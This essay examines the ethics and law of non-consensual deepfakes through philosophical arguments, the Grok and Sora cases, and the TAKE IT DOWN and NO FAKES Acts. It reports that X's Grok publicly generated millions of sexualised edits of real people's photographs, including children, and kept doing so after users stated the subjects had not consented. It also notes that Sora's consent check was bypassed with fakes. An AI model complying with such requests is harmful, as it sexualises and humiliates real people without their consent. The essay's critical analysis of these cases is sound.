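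Kirkpatrick compares making a fake of someone without their consent to walking through their house while they are out. The intruder wrongs the owner even if he damages nothing and the owner never finds out. Philosophers call this a bare wronging. A creditor who forges your signature on a cheque for exactly what you owe him also wrongs you, because authorising the payment was up to you. In the same way, Kirkpatrick argues, people have an interest in deciding whether somebody may use their face to create a new performance. Publishing the fake causes serious harms in addition to this wrong.

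On this view, a fantasy stays in the mind and doesn't use anyone's features in the relevant sense, whereas even a secret fake is an object in the world. Kirkpatrick concedes that some people won't share the intuition and that the argument is for those who do. The concession matters because most people feel sure that trespass is wrong before they hear a theory of it, but feel less sure about a secret fake.

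Neither argument explains why a sexual fake is worse than a trivial one. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, observes that a fake of a prime minister eating an apple is also made without her consent, but hardly anyone finds it equally wrong. If the difference is that sex is special, Räsänen argues, then selling sexual videos of oneself should also be wrong, because it treats sex as ordinary. People who accept selling such videos therefore can't consistently think that sexual fakes are worse than other fakes.

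That last step doesn't follow. People care more about who enters their bedroom than who enters their front garden, but they don't conclude that renting a bedroom to a paying guest is wrong, because the owner chose to do it. Similarly, a woman may care more about controlling sexual pictures of herself than other pictures, whether she uses that control to keep them private, share them with a partner or sell them.

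### Changing one feature at a time

The table shows what each view most likely implies for the hidden picture, and whether a fake has to be recognisable or deceptive to be wrong.

| View | Is the hidden picture wrong? | Must the person be recognisable? | Must it deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Öhman | Only as part of a wider practice | Not strictly | No |
| de Ruiter | Probably, if she would object | Yes | No, but deception adds to the wrong |
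| Rini and Cohen | Only as domination | Yes | Only to make someone doubt her memory |
| Story and Jenkins | Perhaps not | Yes | No, but a fake that is hard to doubt is worse |
| Benn | Yes | Not if it comes from her photograph | No |
| Kirkpatrick | Yes | The program must use her features | No |

Suppose the man makes a crude pencil sketch of his colleague. Recognisability then matters most for de Ruiter, whose right covers only highly realistic footage, and for Story and Jenkins, since a viewer can easily doubt a sketch. Kirkpatrick generally allows drawings and paintings because the artist interprets the subject, whereas a generator processes her features. That distinction is hard to maintain for a photorealistic painting, because a painter who keeps comparing the canvas with a photograph and correcting the nose does by eye roughly what an identity loss does by gradient. If the painting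 is as exact a sexual picture as the generated one, the colleague has much the same complaint about both.

De Ruiter, like Story and Jenkins, is concerned with whether people recognise someone in a fake. A fake that all of a woman's friends recognise as her may greatly affect her social identity despite a low identity score, while a high-scoring fake that none of them would take for her has little effect. For Benn, a chance resemblance isn't enough to depict someone. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand hasn't depicted him.

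Benn's material connection can link a person to a picture even when no recogniser would match them, and it needs a limit. Using one pixel of someone's photograph for the skin colour in a sexual picture is probably too weak a link to require consent, but Benn leaves open where the line falls. Without a limit, everyone whose photographs trained a generator could veto every sexual picture it produced, which few people would accept. Perhaps even the people in MS-Celeb-1M could do so, because their faces trained the recogniser that guided the generator.

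If the man posts the picture with the word "fake" across it, he deceives nobody who reads the label. An objection based only on dishonesty would then no longer apply, and it never applied to the hidden picture. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* analyses typical deepfakes in terms of honesty. The label would hardly satisfy the colleague, because everyone at work could still look at a realistic sexual picture of her, and she might still have to talk about it. Kirkpatrick compares the label to a forger's confession, which doesn't make the forgery permissible.

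Labels can also fail to make viewers aware that a video is fake. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a crude fake of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The speaker ended by calling the video fake, but Rini and Cohen report that some commenters on the party's page apparently missed this.

Suppose the picture is flattering and shows the colleague winning a marathon. If the man keeps it to himself, few people would see a serious wrong, although he has used her face without asking. This suggests that missing permission doesn't fully explain what makes a fake wrong. If he posts it, she may have to explain to admirers that she never ran the race. De Ruiter's question of whether she would object is a sensible test here because the answer depends on her. In another of de Ruiter's examples, a husband made a fake of his wife as a guest on a famous talk show. He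 could have shown it to her and asked whether she objected.

A fake can do harm even when it is true and sympathetic. Rini and Cohen imagine one in which an actress who has not come out announces that she is proud to be a lesbian. She must then confirm it, deny it or let the video stand as her own statement, although she had wanted to say nothing about it.

**A politician in satire.** Politicians seldom agree to be mocked, so a strict consent rule would let them forbid it. Kirkpatrick permits cartoonists to draw politicians in embarrassing, invented situations, but under the argument against generated likenesses, the same joke seems to require permission if a generator makes it. In a well-known video by BuzzFeed and the comedian Jordan Peele, Barack Obama appears to insult Trump until a split screen reveals Peele speaking the words. The video warns viewers about deepfakes, and it would be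 odd to require Obama's consent for that warning.

Some statutes make exceptions for satire, but an exception should depend on more than the maker's calling the work satire. The best reason for an exception is that citizens need to criticise people who hold power over them, and a realistic parody can do this well if viewers can tell that it is invented. A sexual fake of a minister seldom needs the sex to make a political point, so the case for an exception is much weaker there. Rini and Cohen's idea of illegitimate pressure to speak also helps here. It is fair to press a politician to answer a joke about a broken promise, but not one about an invented act with a pig.

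A politician's consent doesn't always make a fake acceptable either. In another of de Ruiter's examples, an extremist candidate's campaign secretly orders a fake of the candidate abusing a minority. The fake is openly labelled as such so that the candidate can disown it. The candidate has agreed and the label is honest, but the aim is to win votes by stirring up ethnic hatred. The people the campaign wants to harm are not in the recording, and nobody asked for their consent.

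### What valid consent needs

Danaher and Nyholm (2024), in *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates*, look for the minimum conditions that would make a digital copy of someone permissible. They define a duplicate as a partial recreation of a real person that acts at least partly by itself. A talking head that answers questions in someone's voice would qualify, but a still picture doesn't. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* lists their five conditions as consent, some minimal positive value, transparency, steps to limit harm, and a use that respects its context. These conditions apply to pictures by analogy. The hidden picture fails the consent condition, and a label on a published one would satisfy only the transparency condition.

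Consent has to cover the specific use. Benn separates consent to a sexual act, to a picture of it and to the picture's distribution, and face translation adds more steps that need consent. Someone who uploads a selfie to an avatar service may agree to the service computing an embedding and drawing ten cartoons. That doesn't permit the service to train a model on the selfie, let other users generate pictures of her, or make anything sexual. An actor who lets a studio put his face on a stunt double hasn't agreed to appear in an advertisement. If the finished picture also shows somebody else's body, as a face swap does, that person needs to agree as well.

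Clicking "accept" on a page of terms rarely meets this standard, because few people read the terms and many can't easily do without the service. Benn adds that nobody can give open-ended consent to sexual pictures. Pressure from an employer raises a similar problem, because a worker who expects to lose her job if she refuses hasn't freely agreed. *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), a blog post by Danaher about the paper, mentions that employers are proposing to make copies of their employees.

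The duration of consent matters because generators improve. Someone who allowed stiff cartoon avatars in 2020 didn't agree to lifelike video made from the same photographs six years later. The simplest protection is an end date, with a fresh request if the service wants to continue or if its software can do something substantially new. An end date is less suited to a finished film, since the actor can see the scene before agreeing to its release and a studio couldn't sensibly remake the film each year.

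Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* raises the question of how a person can withdraw consent. A service can stop making new pictures of her at once and can delete her photographs and embedding, but it can't recall copies that other people have saved or easily remove her influence from a trained model. An honest request for consent would tell her beforehand what can be undone. According to a description of his interview on the podcast *Pondering AI*, Danaher takes the problem seriously enough to refuse a duplicate of himself. The description stresses how hard it is to limit the risks after release.

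### Who speaks for the dead

Many people think that a fake can wrong the dead, even though the dead can't be humiliated, gaslit or forced to respond in public. Story and Jenkins hold that whether distributing a sexual fake of a dead person is inherently objectionable depends on how long ago the person died. This fits their concern with social identity, since a woman who died last month still has a place in the lives of her children and friends, while nobody alive ever knew a Roman emperor. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues also distinguish recently deceased people from historical ones in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*.

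The person's own instructions should come first. Robin Williams's will forbids commercial use of his voice and image until 25 years after his death. If the person left no instructions, de Ruiter would ask the next of kin, who are usually best placed to know what the person wanted. She notes that relatives can disagree, particularly over large sums of money. Salvador Dalí had no surviving relatives and left his estate to Spain, so the Dalí Foundation there authorised a Florida museum to greet visitors with a synthetic Dalí.

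An heir's permission may settle who can use a dead person's face, but not whether the result is faithful to that person. Opinion was divided over *Rogue One*, a film that recreated the late Peter Cushing in one of his old roles. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes* quotes a commentator who found it creepy, "a dead man's face, a living man's voice". A synthetic recording of John F. Kennedy at least keeps to words he had meant to say, because the speech is the one he was due to give on the day he was assassinated.

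Duplicates need more care when they are used for testimony. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* applies Danaher and Nyholm's conditions to duplicates in Holocaust testimony. If a duplicate answers a question the survivor was never asked, the answer is fabricated evidence in the survivor's name. A relative's approval doesn't change this, because the relative can't supply the missing memory.

Sexual pictures are another limit on what heirs can permit. Benn points out that someone may consent to surgery for an unconscious relative but not to pornography of her. If the same is true after death, an heir who can license an actor's face for a sequel still can't license it for a sexual film.

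## Two services: Grok's edits of strangers' photographs and Sora's consent step

Sora, a video app that OpenAI launched in September 2025, was meant to show a living person only if that person had recorded their face and agreed. In December 2025, the social network X added an image editor to its site that used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The editor let users alter a photograph of anyone they came across without asking that person's permission.

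### What users asked Grok to do

Users edited pictures by writing a short request to Grok's public account on X, which posted the result for everyone to see. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a stranger could therefore find an ordinary photograph, sexualise it and circulate it without leaving the site. Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to the New York Times report *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Users asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual poses. One woman wrote under a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission."

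*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) studied about 50,000 conversations in which Grok made images. It sorted the requests behind non-consensual sexual pictures into overlapping types. About 60% were for more revealing clothes, 54% for a sexualised outfit and 42% for less clothing or more nudity. Others were for a different pose, transparent fabric or a larger body part. Only 5.1% were for a change to the person's facial features.

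Such an edit does harm by keeping the face recognisable, and that last figure fits this. If Grok had put an invented woman in the bikini, the picture would not have shown the woman who posted the photograph, and her colleagues could not have recognised her in it.

xAI has not disclosed whether it trained Aurora, Grok's image model, with an identity loss. Aurora may not have needed one, because an image-editing model can redraw the clothes in a photograph and leave the face almost unchanged. For the same reason, cloaking the photograph might have offered little protection.

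### How many pictures

Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to detect women and sexual content in 525,000 of them, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used an AI tool to analyze a random sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated the results to the 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days.

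Two other counts came out earlier in January. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered more than 20,000 images, and Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a deepfake researcher's analysis of a single day.

| Count | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
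| Bloomberg | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65%, or 3 million in 11 days |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | Conversations that produced non-consensual intimate images | About 3% |

The last row seems to contradict the others because it measures something narrower. CCDH counted any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH didn't examine the prompts. The estimate of 3 million therefore includes images of people who never existed, and presumably of users who asked for a bikini picture of themselves. Conger and colleagues' models couldn't separate these cases either. The widely repeated figures in the millions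 are therefore estimates of sexualised images, and the number of people whose photographs strangers altered is unknown.

It was still very large. If the 3% also held during the January surge, and each conversation produced one image, Grok would have posted about 130,000 non-consensual pictures in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. (Videos take more work than stills, so the comparison flatters Grok a little less than it seems to.)

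The estimate for children rests on a small count. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000, which scales to about 23,000 across all 4.6 million images. Another random sample might easily have contained 80 or 120, which would put the total at about 18,000 or 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the result as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates the finding because 23,000 is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and because CCDH's definition includes swimwear and is wider than most legal ones.

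### Successive restrictions

Around 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. A paywall reduces how many people can request images, but it doesn't protect the person in the photograph. But by 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10%, which suggests that xAI had also begun to filter requests.

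On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block on edits applied worldwide, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, but X blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions didn't extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could go on making sexual pictures in private.

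Later reports suggest that the filters did not block everything. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users told it that the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on the Grok platform. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok in the autumn.

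All these measures restrict what a picture may show, but none requires the depicted person's consent, so a stranger could still put a woman at a political rally or make her look drunk. Attorneys general from more than two dozen states and territories asked for something closer to consent. Their demands, listed in the DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, included letting every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content. That setting would cover only what the user posts, so if a friend posted a photograph of the user, the friend's setting would apply.

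### Investigations without a decision

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns X's duties to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a fault in its age checks, but it had not yet issued provisional findings. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service over the creation of illegal images because Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover that form of generation, so the case excludes a man who makes a sexual fake of a colleague in the app and keeps it to himself.

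The European Commission announced a parallel case on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce serious risks in their services. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the site. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The case was still undecided in early December 2026, when Vergnolle asked whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. An EU ban on generators of non-consensual sexual deepfakes had just taken effect on 2 December (Koever, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, 2026).

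California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, found no public update on California's investigation by November. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, by then the parent company of X and the former xAI.

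Both states rely on consumer-protection law and mainly allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was an unlawful practice. Penalties can reach $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. The company replied that it prohibits such images, that users deliberately got round its protections, and that those users should be prosecuted. Its claim that users got round protections is hard to reconcile with AI Forensics' observation that simple, direct prompts were enough in the first weeks.

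A consumer claim protects the people in the pictures only indirectly, because it depends on what a company told its customers. Some of the depicted people have sued for themselves, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, whose suit Delouya and Gold describe in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*. KQED reported another case, in which a woman says she posted a photograph on 1 January and Grok publicly posted at least six altered versions in two days. A different plaintiff is not alleged to use X. She says her father used Grok to alter childhood pictures of her, which never appeared on X. X's terms direct its users to sue in northern Texas, but as with the second Lensa suit, it is hard to see how terms could bind somebody who never accepted them.

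### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The main federal law on such pictures in the United States is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, and it treats real and synthetic images alike in most respects. It calls a synthetic one a "digital forgery". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that

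- a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, couldn't distinguish it from an authentic image of that person;
- the person did not consent to its publication;
- it doesn't show something the person voluntarily exposed in public or commercially;
- it is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three years for images of minors, for which the conditions differ. Threatening to publish is also a crime, but making a picture is not.

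The test of realism depends on a human viewer, so an identity score would be at most supporting evidence. The person must be identifiable from a face, a likeness or some other distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. A prominent "fake" label might exclude a picture from the definition, because a viewer would consider the label too.

The Act's definition of "intimate" excludes most of what Grok made. It covers exposed genitals or female nipples, sexually explicit conduct, and sexual fluids on a body. Grok typically refused to produce full nudity but complied with requests for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. A stranger who published a bikini edit of a woman's office portrait probably committed no crime under the Act. Some of the pictures showing women covered in fluid may count as intimate.

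The second part of the Act requires platforms to remove pictures, but this duty began on 19 May 2026, too late for the January surge. The depicted person, or somebody acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A notice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which Hays Post republished as *FTC* (2026), confirms that the duty covers deepfakes. Two days is fast for a legal procedure, but in the case above, all six altered pictures could have appeared before the deadline for removing the first.

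Enforcement has started against both individuals and websites. In April 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty to publishing AI-made forgeries, among other offences, in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under the Act. In May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. It can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC asks people to report platforms that miss the deadline.

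Free-speech groups mostly accepted the law's aim but objected to its removal procedure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, warned that 48 hours is too short to check whether a request is honest, so platforms will remove lawful pictures or use crude filters. The Act protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture was lawful, and punishes one that wrongly leaves it up. It has no specific penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the picture no right to a counter-notice. Its exception for matters of public concern applies only to the criminal provisions. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse and had long wanted a federal crime, also opposed the removal rules, partly because an administration could enforce them selectively. Trump had told Congress that he would use the law for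 himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

Supporters can reply that the Act covers only intimate images, and an unflattering caricature of a president isn't one. Wrongly removing a picture is also easier to undo than wrongly leaving it up, because a platform can restore a picture it removed, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have saved. I think this is a good reason to remove pictures first, but not to deny an appeal afterwards. A counter-notice would do victims little harm if the picture stayed down until somebody had reviewed it.

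Minnesota banned the tools themselves, and xAI sued in July 2026 to have the law blocked as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a writer on technology policy, thinks people should shun both nudifying apps and Grok, but called the law ridiculously overbroad. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is easier to defend on this point because it punishes people for publishing particular pictures and does not restrict general-purpose software.

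### How Sora recorded permission

Sora required people to record their face and voice in the app before anyone else could use their likeness. In the short recording, they turned their head and read out numbers on the screen. OpenAI used it to check that a live person was present and to capture the likeness. OpenAI called the result a cameo until a trademark suit by the video-greeting company Cameo led it to rename the feature "characters".

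The person then chose who could use the likeness: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could see and delete any video that included it, even another user's unpublished draft, and could withdraw access altogether. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained Sora with an identity loss, but the permission step would work the same way with or without one.

Sora's consent step comes much closer than a page of terms to the standard that Benn and others set for consent, because the person acts deliberately, knows what the recording is for and can change their mind. Its main weakness at launch was scope. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened his likeness to everyone, and a realistic video soon showed him stealing graphics cards from a shop. Altman could treat this as a joke, but a less famous person who chose "everyone" in order to appear in friends' jokes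 also gave access to strangers with sexual or political purposes. Within a week OpenAI let people attach written limits, such as a ban on political commentary. Withdrawing consent didn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

The check on the recording could also fail. Soon after the launch, Reality Defender reported that it had got past the check with fakes of well-known people made from public footage. The company sells deepfake detection, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but one would expect this weakness in any system that uses a face on a screen as proof of who is consenting.

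### Bryan Cranston and the dead

Sora's permission step applied only to recordings that people added to the app, not to what the model had already learned from its training videos. In the app's first days, users made clips of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had never recorded a likeness, and he took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. A model trained on many hours of a television series may be able to generate its star's likeness from a description of the character, so a filter that blocks only the actor's name isn't enough.

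On 20 October 2025, OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several talent agencies issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its protections against copying the voice and likeness of people who had not opted in. Cranston thanked the company for the change. All of them supported the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas. A private person in the same position would have had no union or agency to negotiate for them, although a model is less likely to have learned their face.

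OpenAI had not required permission to depict the dead. Users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and Zelda Williams asked people to stop sending her synthetic videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams, whose will restricts commercial use of his image. On 16 October, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request. It acknowledged a free-speech interest in depicting historical figures but said that families should ultimately have control. It also let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask it to exclude those figures' likenesses.

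Sora required living people to opt in before others could depict them, but it allowed videos of dead people until somebody objected. Some difference is reasonable, since the dead can't record a cameo and a history teacher shouldn't need an heir's permission to depict Napoleon. But that doesn't explain why the children of someone who died recently should have to discover the videos before they can stop them. OpenAI could have spared them this by requiring the estate's permission for a fixed period after death.

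Early in 2026, OpenAI also began to let some users animate uploaded photographs of people if they confirmed that everyone shown had agreed. The uploader, rather than the person depicted, now gave the assurance of consent. That may be reasonable for a family picture, but someone willing to make a fake of a colleague would presumably also lie about having the colleague's consent.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the app shut down the next month. Its consent step had run for about seven months, too short to learn how often people used their right to withdraw or what they would have wanted years later. The step was also part of the app and didn't cover all of OpenAI's products. The company's GPT-Image swapped most of the faces in the MYSTIQUE test, although the prompt didn't mention permission.

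### YouTube's search for unauthorised copies

A consent step in one app can't prevent fakes made in another. YouTube's likeness detection instead searches uploaded videos for a person's face. YouTube began offering it to creators in its partner programme in October 2025, after a trial with clients of a large talent agency, and extended it in March 2026 to a trial group of politicians, officials and journalists.

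To enrol, a person submits a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube computes a template from the video, compares it with faces in new uploads and shows the person the apparent matches. The person can then ask YouTube to remove a video under its privacy rules, make a copyright claim if the video copies their footage, or leave it alone. YouTube doesn't automatically remove matches, which is sensible because a matching video may be a parody, a news report or the person's own genuine clip.

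As with the advertisements that Meta screens, a fake is easier to find when a face recogniser scores it as a close match to the real person. Fakes that people consider a good likeness but that get low identity scores, like GPT-Image's, may be missed. A lower match threshold would catch more of them but would also fill the person's list with lookalikes.

People who want protection from misuse of their face have to hand over a high-quality record of it. Han and colleagues' reconstructions show what could happen if such templates leaked. In December 2025, CNBC reported that experts were concerned Google's privacy policy could allow the company to train AI models on the enrolment data. YouTube answered that it had never done so and used the data only to verify identity and run the detection. An enforceable promise to use the data only for those purposes would be better than a statement to a journalist,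 especially for people who enrol because they distrust what companies do with their faces.

The FTC's notice directs victims to StopNCII, which requires less from them. It computes a fingerprint of an intimate picture on the person's own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms. The fingerprint can only find copies of a picture the victim already has. To find a fake she has never seen, a service needs some way to recognise her.

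## Laws that require consent or a label for a replica

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate pictures. Suppose a man makes a video that puts a colleague's face on a speaker at a political rally she never attended. She has no public profile. He posts the video publicly with the label "made with AI", and viewers understand that she didn't give the speech, but she never agreed to appear in it. Her legal options, if any, depend on whether the law where she lives regulates making a replica, sharing one or deceiving people with one.

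### What the NO FAKES Act would protect

The main American proposal on digital replicas is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which would give every individual, living or dead, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. It had sixteen sponsors, eight from each party, when it was introduced in the Senate in May 2026. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, an article from the law firm Manatt, counts it as the fourth version in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the May text with an amended one in June.

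Under the amended bill, a digital replica is a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. It either places the person in a scene where they never appeared, as with the nurse, or materially alters the "fundamental character" of a real appearance. Grok's bikini edits would probably count, although most of them fell outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of an intimate image. An anime portrait of the nurse would not count, even if her friends recognised her, because it isn't highly realistic.

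The bill makes people liable only for replicas they release to the public, and only if they know that nobody authorised the replica or deliberately avoid finding out. A man who makes a fake video of a colleague without asking her is not liable if he watches it alone and deletes it. If he publishes it, he is liable because he knows she never agreed. A friend who shares the video in the honest belief that she agreed is not liable, and can remain so by taking it down as soon as he learns that she didn't.

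The bill also covers some tools. A company is liable for distributing a product if its main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of a "specifically identified" person, if it has little other commercial use, or if the company promotes it for that purpose. A model fine-tuned to draw one actress could be covered. SimSwap and PuLID accept a photograph of anybody, so their developers probably wouldn't be liable for distributing them. The bill also protects suppliers of such general tools from liability for what users publish. Training a tool with an identity loss doesn't change either point. Grok is a harder case because its own account posted the pictures.

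### Licences and heirs

The right is a form of property, but creditors can't take it in a bankruptcy, and a living person can't sell it, only license it for up to ten years at a time. The licence must be in writing, signed by that person, and include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. If the person is under 18, a court must approve the licence, which can last up to five years and must end by their eighteenth birthday.

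These rules would stop an employer from acquiring the rights to a worker's face for life, but the protection is weaker than it appears. American law generally accepts electronic signatures, so clicking to accept a page of terms might count as signing. The limits do not apply to a licence under a union agreement that deals with replicas. A replica made under a licence may also stay in use on the same terms after the licence expires, which is sensible for a finished film but less so for an advertisement the person now regrets.

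After a death, the heirs hold the right for ten years. They can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness in the previous two years. Having a film or recording of the person on sale is enough. An actor's estate could therefore renew for decades without doing anything new, while the nurse's family would probably lose the right after ten years. Robin Williams died in 2014, so his estate would have to use a special window for people who died long before the law. That window closes 90 days after the law takes effect.

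### Notices and damages

Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) introduces the bill as a removal procedure, which is how most people would encounter it. A site that hosts users' uploads becomes liable for the nurse's video only after it receives a proper notice or a court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one. Her notice must identify her and the video, and state her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The site must then remove the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". The bill has no 48-hour deadline like the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

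A site that mainly shows users' uploads must also remove copies that people post later, if they match the video's digital fingerprint. The fingerprint may be a cryptographic hash, which is a number computed from a file. Changing one pixel changes the hash completely, so a cropped copy could go undetected. The site may use a method that tolerates such changes, but it doesn't have to. The duty doesn't cover copies posted before the site processed her notice, and sites don't have to search for her face. If her colleague makes a second video from the same photograph, she has to find it and send another notice. YouTube's likeness detection already does more than the bill would require, because it searches for the face itself.

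The minimum damages depend on who broke the rule.

| Who is liable | Minimum damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

An online service that ignored the rules would reach the maximum after 150 displays. If the victim's actual losses plus the defendant's profits exceed the minimum, the defendant pays their total instead, and a court can add punitive damages for a wilful violation. The $5,000 minimum is important to the nurse because she would struggle to prove that the video cost her money. The rule on legal fees is also important to her, because a successful plaintiff recovers them but a successful defendant does so only if the plaintiff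 sued in bad faith. If the uploader is anonymous, a court clerk can order the site to identify him once she has filed the correct papers.

The bill counts as intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, the American law that usually shields websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, so without that classification the nurse could sue her colleague but would have a much weaker claim against the site.

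The colleague's label would not help him, because the bill rules out any defence based on telling the public that a replica is unauthorised or comes from AI. But documentaries and biographical works may show a replica of a real person without permission, unless it creates the false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. A clear label on a reconstructed scene would help a documentary maker stay within that exception.

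### Satire and Senator Cruz's objections

Further exceptions apply to news, sports and public affairs coverage to which the replica is relevant, to fleeting or negligible uses, and to "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". None of them covers sexually explicit conduct. The colleague might be able to argue that an exception applies if his video mocked a real speech the nurse gave at a council meeting. It is hard to see what he would be commenting on if he invented a speech for someone with no public role.

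*The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the bill would make it easier to suppress lawful speech. The foundation had signed a letter asking the Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill in that form. The sponsors present the bill as a protection against abuse. In *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), published by her office, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected to giving "scammers and online predators a free pass" to exploit people's voices and likenesses. The sponsors can also point to the bill's satire exception and to its counter-notice procedure, which lets a user contest a removal.

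The exception would protect a satirist in court, but many disputes would end once the site removed the material. Suppose a comedian posts an obviously invented video of a senator a week before an election, and the senator's office sends a notice. The site risks at least $25,000 by leaving the video up and nothing under the bill by taking it down. It would owe no more than actual damages if it reasonably believed that the video was not a digital replica, but the bill gives no similar protection to a site that reasonably believed the video was satire.

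To get the video back under the NO FAKES Act, the comedian must sign a statement under penalty of perjury in front of a notary, give an address and telephone number that the site will pass on to the senator, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site may then restore the video, but it doesn't have to. If it does, it must wait at least 14 days, by which time the election is over, and the Act sets no maximum wait. Under the older American procedure for copyright complaints, an electronic signature is enough, and sites are expected to restore the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

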